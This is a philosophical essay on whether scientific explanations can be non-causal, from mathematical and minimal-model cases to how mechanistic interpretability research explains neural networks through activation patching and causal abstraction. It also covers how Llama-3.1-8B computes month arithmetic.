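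A supporter of Batterman can object that renormalisation doesn't describe anything that happens in the iron. The spins don't average themselves into blocks, and the rounds of the procedure aren't stages in time. Sullivan replies to such arguments that an explanation can rely on mathematics and still be causal, as Lange concludes about the charged wire. For Sullivan, an explanation is non-causal only if the element mainly responsible for its success is not tied to any causes. The division of 23 by 3 may meet this condition. But physicists start renormalisation from a formula for how spins or molecules affect each other, and they rely on a physical law that relates energy to probability, so the link between the iron and its exponent is not purely mathematical, unlike the link between the bridges and the walk. Sullivan claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who call the explanation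 non-causal, and this claim seems correct.

Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, offer a case in which the dependence itself may not be causal. Kleiber's law states that an animal's resting metabolic rate is proportional to its mass to the power 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. The law holds roughly across 21 orders of magnitude of mass. One explanation, which biologists dispute, starts from the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that carry resources through a body. If such a network reaches the whole body, ends in units of a fixed size and wastes as little energy as possible, then in *d* dimensions the exponent is *d*/(*d* + 1). That is 3/4 for three-dimensional bodies and would be 2/3 for flat ones.

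This answers a what-if question, but Saatsi and Pexton don't think the number of dimensions causes the exponent, since nobody could intervene on it for all the organisms the law covers. They conclude that explaining a regularity requires only information about dependence, while explaining a single fact, such as the length of one pendulum, also requires the dependence to be causal. Their own example of the flatworm, a nearly flat animal, weakens the case a little, because if evolution can flatten a body, being effectively two-dimensional begins to look like a feature that a change could produce, much like the thickness of the iron.

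### Neurons and minimal models

Lauren Ross and Mazviita Chirimuuta brought these ideas into neuroscience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the work of both among the candidates for non-causal explanation.

Ross's example, from 2015, concerns how neurons respond to a steady current. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin noticed that some nerve fibres begin to fire very slowly once the current passes a threshold, and fire faster as it increases. Physiologists call these class I neurons. They can have quite different ion channels, and detailed models of them contain different equations. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed mathematically that near the threshold many of these models reduce to a single one:

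dθ/d*t* = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)η

Here θ is an angle that gives the neuron's position in its firing cycle, and η measures how far the input exceeds the threshold. In suitable units the neuron fires at a rate of √η/π, so quadrupling η doubles the rate. Ross argued that neuroscientists explain why such different neurons behave alike by showing that their molecular differences disappear in the reduction. This is the kind of explanation Batterman described in physics.

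To illustrate the scaling of neurons' responses in Chirimuuta's 2014 example, suppose each neuron's response equals its own input divided by the sum of 10 and the group's total input. Two neurons with inputs of 10 and 30 respond with 0.2 and 0.6. If a brighter light multiplies both inputs by ten, they respond with about 0.24 and 0.73. The second response is still three times the first, though neither has risen by much. This is useful because neurons can signal only over a limited range. Researchers have found the same computation in the visual systems of mammals and the olfactory system of the fruit fly, where different mechanisms appear to carry it out.

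Mechanists can reply to Ross that they require only relevant detail, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained. The channels that differ between class I neurons are irrelevant to the behaviour all these neurons share, so by the mechanists' own standard a good explanation of that behaviour omits those channels. It still includes the input current, which an experimenter can change to alter the firing rate. This is a fair answer to the charge that the explanation is non-causal, but a weaker defence of the claim that it is mechanistic, because the reduced equation contains no parts, only a position in a cycle and an input.

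Defenders of the causal requirement concede less to Chirimuuta. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver regard computational models as at best mechanism sketches. Michael Rescorla, using Woodward's theory, counts such a model as a causal explanation if it correctly describes how changing the inputs would change the outputs. Neither reply addresses efficiency, which Chirimuuta thinks explains why circuits perform the computation at all. A defender of the causal requirement can adapt Lange's point about cicadas here. An efficient computation is common in brains only if it has a causal history in which evolution, development or learning favoured it. The mathematics explains the narrower fact that a circuit which scales its responses in this way can encode a wide range of inputs with a limited range of signals.

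## The view that these explanations are causal after all

Replies to Sober and Chirimuuta often point to a cause that the explanation seemed to omit, such as the food a son needs or the evolution of a brain. David Lewis's defence of causal explanation is more general, because it also covers explanations that name no cause. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), he held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, which includes its causes, their causes, and so on.

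The causal history of a car crash includes an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, but also the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could recite all of it, so people pick out the parts that interest the listener. The information they give can be very abstract, as when an engineer explains a shaking machine by resonance without knowing which part is resonating. The information can also be negative. In one of Lewis's examples, a CIA man is present when a dignitary drops dead, and the explanation is that his presence was a coincidence. We learn that the causal history doesn't include a plot, but we don't learn any of the causes.

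Lewis therefore didn't share Salmon's demand that explanations trace processes. When we say that we have lungs because they keep us alive, Lewis took us to mean that lungs came from some process that tends to produce life-sustaining organs, whatever that process is. He didn't even require an explanation to cite a cause, only to give some information about causes. This looser causal requirement is much easier to defend.

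Light is a harder case for Lewis. Suppose a beam crosses a block of uneven glass from A to B, passing through C. By Fermat's principle, light takes the quickest path, and C lies on it. But which path is quickest depends partly on glass that the light reaches only after C, and that glass can't have caused the beam to pass through C. Lewis doubted that C's being on the quickest path explains why the beam passes through it. If it does, he thought, that is because the listener already knows that light bends according to the glass around it, and so learns something about the glass between A and C.

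### Stars, meteors and unpreventable events

Lewis also discussed Railton's example of a collapsing star. The star stops shrinking, supposedly because the Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from sharing a quantum state, leaves no smaller state for it to be in. Lewis replied that we still learn something about the causal history of the stopping, namely that nothing caused it except whatever caused the collapse.

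Skow, in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?* (2014), points out that the physics in this example is wrong. The electrons can't run out of states, because there are infinitely many at higher energies. The exclusion principle forces many of them into these higher states, which produces an outward pressure. The star stops shrinking when this pressure balances gravity, so the explanation is an ordinary causal one.

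Skow's own defence extends Lewis's idea to explanations that cite only a law. For example, a meteor is travelling slower than light because no material object can go that fast. Woodward denies that this explanation is causal, since it doesn't identify any condition on which the meteor's speed depends. We learn from it, Skow replies, that no physically possible change to earlier conditions would have made the meteor go faster than light. Skow argues that this is causal information, just as it is causal information that a particular earlier event made a difference.

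Skow treats mathematical explanations in the same way. A theorem of topology implies that if temperature and pressure vary continuously over the earth's surface, there is always a pair of opposite points with the same temperature and the same pressure. He concedes that the theorem doesn't rule out any causal history of this fact. But we learn from it that nothing could have prevented such a pair from existing, and he counts that as causal information too.

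*There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)* objects that Skow's theory is too permissive. A falling barometer, for example, lets us rule out causal histories of a storm in which the air pressure stayed high, but it doesn't explain the storm. Skow could answer that the reading is only evidence about the storm's causes, not a fact about them. But this answer makes it harder to count a theorem about continuous functions as causal information, because the theorem isn't a fact about causes either.

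Skow also sets aside explanations that identify what a fact consists in, which he regards as obviously non-causal. An example is a chemist's explanation that glass is fragile because of its molecular structure. Much of what the new mechanists call constitutive explanation is of this kind. Skow also includes the geometrical explanation of why moving objects are shorter, and Woodward's slow clock on the spaceship presumably belongs here too. Skow's thesis therefore doesn't defend the causal requirement against these cases.

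Skow later offered another defence, which separates the reasons why an event happened from the reasons why those are reasons. On this view, the mother failed to share her strawberries equally because she had 23 of them and three children. The fact that 3 doesn't divide 23 is the reason why those numbers stopped her, not a further reason why she failed. The distinction is useful, but Salmon could not have relied on it, because he held that explaining the soldier's leukaemia also requires explaining why being near the blast was relevant. By that standard, the arithmetic belongs in the explanation of the mother's failure.

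### Strevens's procedure

Strevens has a more detailed theory of how an explanation can leave out nearly everything about a causal process and still be causal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the procedure for explaining a single event goes roughly like this:

1. Begin with a model of the physical influences on the event. The model consists of premises from which it follows logically that the event happened, and the derivation must run in the same direction as the causation, from cause to effect.
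2. Remove every premise that the derivation doesn't need.
3. Weaken the remaining premises as far as possible, provided that the event still follows.
4. What is left are the facts that made a difference to whether the event happened, and these explain it.

Suppose a red stone weighing 400 grams hits a window at 15 metres a second and shatters it. The second step removes the colour. The third replaces the exact weight and speed with the fact that the stone was heavy and fast enough to break the glass. The exact values affect how the window shatters, but not whether it does. The procedure also removes the chalk on Hitchcock's cue ball from the explanation, because the eight ball's fall follows from the momentum alone.

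Strevens lets physics determine what counts as a causal influence, and his theory works whether one understands influence in terms of conserved quantities or interventions. The procedure can thus start from the processes that Salmon wanted to trace, but the finished explanation omits most of them. His theory therefore keeps the causal requirement but gives up the strict mechanism requirement.

Suppose a woman tries to cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once, and fails. A full physical model would include every step she took. Her failure still follows from the model if we leave out her shoes and the weather, and describe her route only as "some continuous path over the land and these bridges". We can also reduce the layout to the fact that more than two areas had an odd number of bridges. But if we reduce the layout to "seven bridges in some arrangement", her failure no longer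 follows.

What remains is Euler's explanation, which Strevens regards as causal because it describes very abstractly how a walker can move through the city. The theorem states a limit on the paths that any causal process of this kind can take, and we need it to see why the remaining facts guarantee failure. Lange would object that the theorem is then only a tool for deriving the failure, and that the procedure doesn't explain why the failure is more inevitable than any causal law could make it. Strevens can reply that deriving the failure from the facts that made a difference explains why it happened, and that how inevitable it was is a separate question.

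### The cohesion condition

The third step needs a limit, because one can always weaken a premise by adding alternatives. A sonic boom can also shatter a window, so "a stone hit it or a sonic boom did" is weaker than "a stone hit it", and the shattering still follows. Franklin-Hall's pigeon raised the same problem for Woodward. Strevens rules out such combinations by requiring cohesion, which roughly means that all the processes a premise covers must be similar at the level of fundamental physics. A premise can therefore cover stones of slightly different weights, but not both stones and sonic booms.

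This is a problem for the predator and prey equations. Wolves hunting moose and ladybirds eating aphids are very different physical processes, yet ecologists may use the same equations for both. Andersen, in *Complements, Not Competitors*, discusses a consequence of these equations called the Volterra principle. Under this principle, a poison that kills both species makes prey more common relative to predators.

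Suppose aphids multiply at a rate of 1 a month without ladybirds, and ladybirds die off at a rate of 0.5 a month without aphids. In the model, the average number of aphids is proportional to the ladybirds' death rate, and the average number of ladybirds is proportional to the aphids' growth rate. If a farmer's spray kills both insects at an extra rate of 0.1 a month, the ladybirds' death rate rises to 0.6 and the aphids' growth rate falls to 0.9. Aphids therefore become 20 per cent more common on average, and ladybirds 10 per cent less common. The same would happen with moose and wolves.

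Strevens answers that scientists often take part of a causal story for granted. An ecologist can treat hunting and digestion as black boxes and explain the effect of the spray by the rates alone. Strevens accepts this as an explanation, but thinks that opening the boxes could in principle deepen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes such explanations as incomplete if nobody can say how such different systems come to follow the same generalisation.

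That seems right if we want to know why the equations fit ladybirds at all. (They may not fit well, since, according to Räz, many mathematical population biologists doubt that the model is realistic.) But if the equations hold and the rates are fixed, the details of a ladybird's digestion make no difference to the spray's effect. Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance accounts for this more easily than the cohesion condition does.

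The cohesion requirement also causes a problem for Strevens's account of the bridges. Euler's argument applies equally to a walker in Königsberg and to a pulse of light in a network of glass fibres with the same layout, though the two systems are physically very different. Strevens would need either a separate explanation for each or another set of black boxes, yet the same fact about the layout seems to explain why neither the walker nor the pulse can cross every link exactly once.

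Jansson and Saatsi (2016), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, also deny that abstract explanations work in a special way, and argue that one can extend an existing account of causal explanation to cover them. Even Lange agrees that many of the examples are causal. According to a review of his 2016 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he classes equilibrium explanations as causal. His case for non-causal explanation rests mainly on mathematics and on laws that he thinks constrain other laws.

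### Hidden causes in the strawberries

Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, argue that Lange's mathematical examples are causal too. They count physical facts that keep the number of strawberries fixed, such as conservation of mass, as part of the explanation. Similarly, the theorem about opposite points on the earth applies only if temperature varies continuously. But it can jump where a liquid meets its vapour, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee a matching pair of points, though there might still be one.

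They regard the fixed layout of the bridges as ordinary background, because the bridges could each shift a few centimetres every few minutes without affecting Euler's result. So they don't claim to find a hidden cause in this case. They object instead that the explanation is trivial, and they illustrate this with honeycombs. Bees build hexagonal cells because natural selection favoured bees that saved wax, and because hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total length of wall. This explanation is partly causal. But if we ask why bees that build the most economical comb build hexagons, we have moved natural selection from the answer into the question, and the answer contains only geometry.

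One can make the same move with Woodward's charged wire as with the flagpole and its shadow. Jha and colleagues conclude that Lange must either allow this move, which makes nearly every application of mathematics a distinctively mathematical explanation, or reject it, which leaves no such explanations.

Lange's best reply is that no structure in the world seems to make 23 indivisible by 3. If strawberries merged like raindrops, the mother might end up with 21 and share them equally, but 23 would still not be divisible by 3. Physical facts explain why there are still 23 strawberries after she hands them out, but they don't explain why 23 can't be divided into three equal groups.

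This reply seems correct, and Jha and colleagues don't entirely reject it, since they suggest that these are mixed explanations, in which causes and mathematics both contribute. A mixed explanation satisfies the causal requirement, but it doesn't follow that its mathematical part works by describing causes. The charge of triviality doesn't show that it does, either. If nearly every application of mathematics can be turned into a non-causal explanation, such explanations are more common and less remarkable than Lange thought.

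### How much depends on the word "causal"

Andersen distinguishes two senses of "causal explanation". In the broad sense, an explanation is causal if it involves causes in the explanandum, the explanans or the link between them. In the narrow sense, the link must be causal. Andersen prefers the narrow sense because almost any explanation with empirical content is causal in the broad sense, so calling an explanation causal adds very little.

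Andersen also thinks that causal and mathematical explanations often answer slightly different questions that people have confused. If we ask why aphids became more common in one field after the farmer sprayed it, the answer is causal. The spray slowed the aphids' growth but also killed the ladybirds that were eating them. If we ask why spraying must have this effect in *every* system that the equations describe, the answer is algebraic. Asking why one walker failed in Königsberg differs in the same way from asking why everyone who tried failed. Andersen adds that a single precise question can sometimes have answers of both kinds.

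Much of the disagreement between Skow and Lange is therefore verbal. They can agree on every fact about the bridges, including that no cause could have produced a successful walk. Skow counts this last fact as causal information, but Lange denies that the explanation works by supplying it. Skow (2018) observes in *Of strawberries and energy conservation* that other philosophers draw the line between causal and non-causal explanation differently from Lange.

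But they also disagree about what an explanation must contain, and choosing a definition doesn't settle that. If Lewis is right, an argument that gives us no information about an event's causes can't explain the event. Lange's example of 23 spots of light counts against this, because we can explain why the spots don't form three equal groups without knowing anything about the lamps that produce them.

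## How mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network

Anyone with the right files can record every causal step in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do for the pressure of a gas. A network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as a sentence turned into numbers. Each unit in a later layer multiplies numbers from earlier layers by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. An automatic training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are good. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has about 8 billion weights and uses nearly all of them to produce each word or piece of a word.

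A researcher can save every activation and repeat the run exactly, which gives a complete trace. The trace confirms that these inputs and weights lead to this output, but it doesn't show which activations mattered or what the network would have answered to a slightly different question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that "we understand each individual part; however, we do not understand the system". This supports Woodward's objection about the gas, because we have a complete trace and still can't explain why the network gave its answer.

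### Charge in a chip

Applied to a computer running a network, Salmon's later definitions pick out events in the hardware. The computer stores each activation as a pattern of electric charge. Charge is a conserved quantity, so the moving charges are causal processes, and they exchange energy with the material of the chip in causal interactions. The activation is not a conserved quantity, because a unit can turn a total of −3 into 0 without requiring a compensating change elsewhere in the network.

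A full account of how the charge moves would describe one particular chip. The same network could run on another company's chip, where the charge would take different paths, or a person could do the calculations on paper, and the answer would be the same apart from small rounding differences. In Woodward's terms, the paths of the charge are irrelevant to the answer once the activations are fixed. They do matter for some other questions. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, gives the example of running a large language model on a smartphone, where the speed of the hardware may affect whether the computation succeeds.

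Salmon's earlier mark test fits the computation better. If someone changes an activation halfway through the network, later activations usually show the change. But Salmon also required a process to follow a continuous path through space and time, and a chip moves the activations between memory and processor in whatever order the software sets. Salmon could still have called the computation a coarse-grained mechanism, as he did with natural selection, but only by dropping the requirement to trace a process.

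### Patching as intervention

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability rely heavily on activation patching. In the usual form, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, they run the network on a "clean" input that produces the behaviour of interest and on a "corrupted" input that doesn't. They then copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one and measure how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If copying one activation from the Paris run makes "Paris" more likely in the Seattle run, that activation helps to determine which city the model outputs. In ablation, a related experiment, researchers set an activation to zero or to its average. A survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), calls such interventions the "gold standard" for finding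 which parts of a model matter.

Patching an activation comes very close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. The researcher's code alone fixes the activation, and only what depends on it changes, a degree of control that doctors running a drug trial rarely have.

This explanation is causal because it concerns a network running on a computer, where a researcher can overwrite an activation and the calculation continues from the new value. The network is also a mathematical function, whose inputs and weights determine its output by arithmetic, much as the arrangement of Königsberg's bridges guarantees the walkers' failure. Within the function, an activation can only have the value that its inputs give it, so asking what a different value would have led to is like asking what would have happened if 23 had been divisible by 3. Mathematics can therefore explain why the function has a certain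 value. Explaining why the word "Seattle" appeared on the screen also requires causes, because it depends on the physical fact that the machine does the arithmetic correctly, which a faulty chip could make false.

Finding out what every patch would do is much harder than recording a complete trace. Some parts matter only in combination, so testing each one separately isn't enough. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) puts the number of runs needed for a complete causal account of *n* components at 2ⁿ, one for every set of components that researchers could patch together. For just 28 components, that is about 268 million runs. Researchers therefore have to choose which patches to try, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the results depend on which inputs they compare, how large a piece of the network they patch and how they measure the effect.

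### Causal abstraction and a network small enough to check

Patching can show where in a network something matters without showing what the network computes. To find that out, researchers propose a simpler causal model and test whether it behaves like the network when they intervene on both. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from Woodward's account of explanation and say exactly what a match requires. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a translation between them under which two procedures always give the same result:

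- intervene on the network, run it, and translate the outcome into the terms of the simple model
- translate the intervention first, make it in the simple model, and run that.

In symbols, τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i)). Here *L* is the network, *H* is the simple model and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's states into the simple model's states, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model.

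A network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, shows why the interventions matter. It has two units in the middle and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. It may compute OR (1 if at least one input is on) and subtract AND (1 if both are on), or it may count the inputs that are on and subtract twice AND.

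| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y | OR minus AND | Count minus twice AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Both explanations give the right output for every input, so we can't choose between them by watching the network's behaviour. We can distinguish them by patching h₂, which is AND in both. On the input (1, 1), h₂ is 1. If we copy this value into a run on (1, 0), h₁ is still 1, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1. "Count minus twice AND" predicts this output, but "OR minus AND" predicts 1 − 1 = 0.

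Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches on which the network and the simple model agree. There are 16 ways to copy h₂ from a run on one of the four inputs into a run on any of the four. "Count minus twice AND" is right about all 16. "OR minus AND" is right about 10, or 62.5 per cent, but in all ten the copied value is the same as the one it replaces. It is wrong about all six patches that change h₂, so a moderately good score can mean very little. An explanation may also fit some inputs well and others badly, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts the inputs into groups before judging the explanation.

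The patch sets h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which never happens on a real input. Woodward doesn't require interventions to occur naturally, though, and this one reveals a real difference between the explanations. Artificiality is a more serious concern in a large model, where an unnatural combination of activations may set off computations that play no part in the model's normal behaviour.

Whether the explanation passes also depends on the translation. We matched OR with h₁, but we could instead match it with h₁ − h₂, which is 0, 1, 1 and 1 on the four inputs. Since y = (h₁ − h₂) − h₂, the output is again OR minus AND. To switch AND on in the run on (1, 0) while keeping this new OR fixed, we have to raise h₂ to 1 and h₁ to 2. The output is then 2 − 2 = 0, as "OR minus AND" predicts, so the explanation that failed before now passes. Geiger and colleagues therefore define what a network computes relative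 to a set of permitted translations. This leaves open whether a network has a single correct mechanism.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by always matching one variable with one unit or group of units, because trained networks often spread information across many units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of shapes and judges whether both pairs match or neither does. A simple model of this task checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers found no group of units in the middle of the network that matched the model's variables directly. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations so that its axes lined up with those variables.

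A patch in a large language model can also produce an output that neither original run produced, like the −1 in the small network. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. The right answer was coffee for one story and tea for another. The researchers copied the activations at the last position in the text from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to tea, but copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to beer, the other drink in the coffee story.

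Prakash and colleagues explain this by saying that the middle layers hold something like "the first drink mentioned", and that the model looks up the drink's name later. The first drink was tea in the tea story but beer in the coffee story. If the middle layers had already held the name, the patch would have produced tea. Prakash and colleagues' simple causal model had predicted beer, and this is much better evidence for the causal model than another correct answer would have been.

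### How Llama works out six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". It gets 82 per cent of these right when the number of months to add is between 1 and 12. They found that Llama adds 6 and 8 to make 14, as it does in ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. Although language models represent the months as points on a circle, Llama does not find the answer by moving six steps round the circle from August.

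They first searched for an 8-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional activations that carries the starting month. To test a candidate, they copied the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should make the model answer "December". Such patches worked more than 95 per cent of the time just before one block of units in layer 18 of 32. Just after that block, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower. They concluded that the block combines the month with the number of months to add.

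The researchers used further patches to test whether the block was adding. When they copied activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. They also copied activations from questions about months into unrelated sums. In more than 60 per cent of cases the model gave the predicted number, such as 14 for six months after August, or that number plus 100. It never gave a month. The patches also produced different results for 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, which would be hard to explain if the model were only moving round a circle of twelve.

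These experiments also help to explain some of the model's mistakes. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the correct sum is 30. When the researchers patched from questions the model had answered wrongly, the correct sum still came out 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 of the block's roughly 14,000 units, or neurons. Setting these 28 to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting all the block's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the first group indicates an even number, the second a number two more than a multiple of five, and the third a number ending in 2. Together with the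 groups for longer cycles, these narrow the answer to 22. When the researchers silenced only the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the model gave more weight to neighbouring answers such as 21 and 23.

The researchers detected the circle of months in the activations at the word "August", but they couldn't find it where the adding takes place. A pattern that is easy to see in the trace may therefore play no part in the step we want to explain, like the blue chalk on the cue ball.

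The researchers acknowledge several gaps in the study. They didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February, although it seems to make many of its mistakes at that step. They probably missed some neurons that help with large sums. They studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards. Altering the model's activations along these cycles changed its answers only when the changes were ten times larger than normal, so other parts of the computation may matter too.

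### A definition that cites Salmon

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation that its researchers look for. They require an explanation to be:

- model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as tools or a method for choosing words
- ontic, which means that it refers to real entities
- causal-mechanistic, which means that it gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps
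- falsifiable, which means that tests could show it to be wrong.

They cite Salmon for "ontic", and Salmon, Woodward and Lewis together for "causal-mechanistic". But those three disagree about what an explanation needs, and the demand for an unbroken chain is closest to Salmon's view. If we apply that demand strictly, the study of Llama's addition doesn't meet it, because the study doesn't include the step from 14 to February. But it would be odd to conclude that the study isn't mechanistic interpretability.

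Their idea of explanatory faithfulness fits the practice better. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer and its final outputs match too. In the small network, "count minus twice AND" meets this standard exactly. "OR minus AND" doesn't if we match OR with h₁, because on the input (1, 1) OR is 1 and h₁ is 2.

The ontic condition is harder to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends partly on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. For example, someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe may need a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it. This is compatible with the ontic condition if the facts determine which explanations are true and we choose among those according to our purposes. But it isn't always clear that the entities in an explanation exist in the network.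 *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces steps through a "replacement model", in which more readable parts, trained to give similar results, replace some of the original ones. Those parts exist in the replacement, but we need further evidence that anything in the original corresponds to them.

### The search for parts

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the field to the biology that inspired the new mechanists. They think researchers should study a complex AI system as they would an organism, by dividing its behaviour into simpler functions and finding the parts that perform them. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a "phone" label on it. Showing that the label influenced the result doesn't explain why the model relied on the label and ignored the apple. Researchers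 later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written text, which makes the mistake easy to explain and lets us predict similar ones.

Rabiza adds a case in which researchers also rebuilt the mechanism they had described. Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied neurons that detect curves in an image network called InceptionV1. They worked out how simpler line detectors feed into the curve detectors, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to match their description. The handmade curve detectors behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence for the description, because detectors built from one that left out something essential would probably not have worked.

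Rabiza acknowledges that a strict mechanist may refuse to call a network a mechanism, because a description of a network leaves out the computer's physical details, and suggests treating such descriptions as mechanism sketches, Craver's label for the Hodgkin-Huxley model. This concedes too much, because filling in what a sketch leaves out should improve the explanation, and adding voltages to the account of Llama's addition wouldn't help explain why it answers "February". The account is missing the conversion from 14 to February, which researchers can look for among the activations without studying the chip.

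The mechanists' difficulty in saying what counts as a part also arises for neural networks. A single neuron may respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into "features" that are easier to interpret. In a study that Rabiza describes, researchers at Anthropic broke the activations of 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features. But the number of features depends on the researchers' choices, and what looks like one feature at one setting can split into several at another.

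Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this is a problem only if one assumes that each network has a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without insisting that only one level is real. Similarly, Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. This is a good answer when smaller parts make up larger ones, as molecules make up cells, but it is less convincing when two decompositions of the same layer cut across each other.

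Some researchers have recently returned to studying neurons as the parts of a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that much of the apparent confusion inside networks came from weak tools and flaws in older designs. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of them are after improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons in language models generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The 28 neurons in Llama also suggest that neurons can be useful parts, at least for addition.

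### Which account fits the practice

These researchers test an explanation by Woodward's standard, changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They look for the kind of parts that interest the new mechanists. Llama's 28 neurons roughly pass Craver's revised test for components, since giving the model a sum activates them and silencing them spoils most of its answers. But mechanists such as Craver and Glennan themselves rely on Woodward's account of causation. Almost nothing in the research depends on following a conserved quantity.

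The practice therefore satisfies the causal requirement. It satisfies the mechanism requirement only in the new mechanists' broad sense, not in Salmon's original one.

Networks also make it harder to answer Franklin-Hall's objection that, by Woodward's standard of depth, the most detailed explanation should always be the best. The complete microscopic explanation of a gas was imaginary, but Llama's exists as a file of 8 billion weights and the rules for using them. Anyone with a suitable computer can use these to calculate the result of any patch, yet people who have the file still don't understand how Llama adds. Woodward's reply that one has to actually produce an explanation doesn't help much here, because running the network does produce an answer to each question.

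Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance is more useful. If the model has reached the sum 14, and changing its activations in ways that keep the sum at 14 hardly affects its answer, then explaining the answer by the sum leaves out very little that matters. The patches by Feucht and colleagues partly support this, since activations from "6+8=" and "six months after August" can often replace each other. But the patches don't always work, so some of the omitted detail probably matters.

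This still shows only that the short explanation is about as good as the file, whereas researchers prefer the short explanation. An advocate of the ontic conception can say that the facts in the file explain everything and that researchers just pick out the important ones. But they do so to help people understand, predict and control the model, and a network can lack an explanation that serves those purposes even when its every number is public. The epistemic conception therefore describes this work better than the ontic one that Ayonrinde and Jaburi build into their definition.

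How much of the mechanism researchers try to find also depends on what they need it for. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its main long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into components. The team now prioritizes work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

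## Whether a network has one correct mechanism to find

Salmon and many of the new mechanists regard a mechanism as a fact in the world, which an explanation describes correctly or incorrectly. No one disputes a neural network's weights and activations, but researchers want a simpler account of what the network computes, and they usually accept one if it passes certain tests. If each network has one correct mechanism at this simpler level, good tests should single it out. One way to check is to count how many accounts pass for a network small enough to search completely.

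### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks that compute simple logical functions. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

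The first way is to look for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what each unit in it does. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate by deciding which of its activations stand for 0 and which for 1. They kept a reading of a circuit only if the value of every gate followed from the values of the gates feeding into it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 acceptable readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

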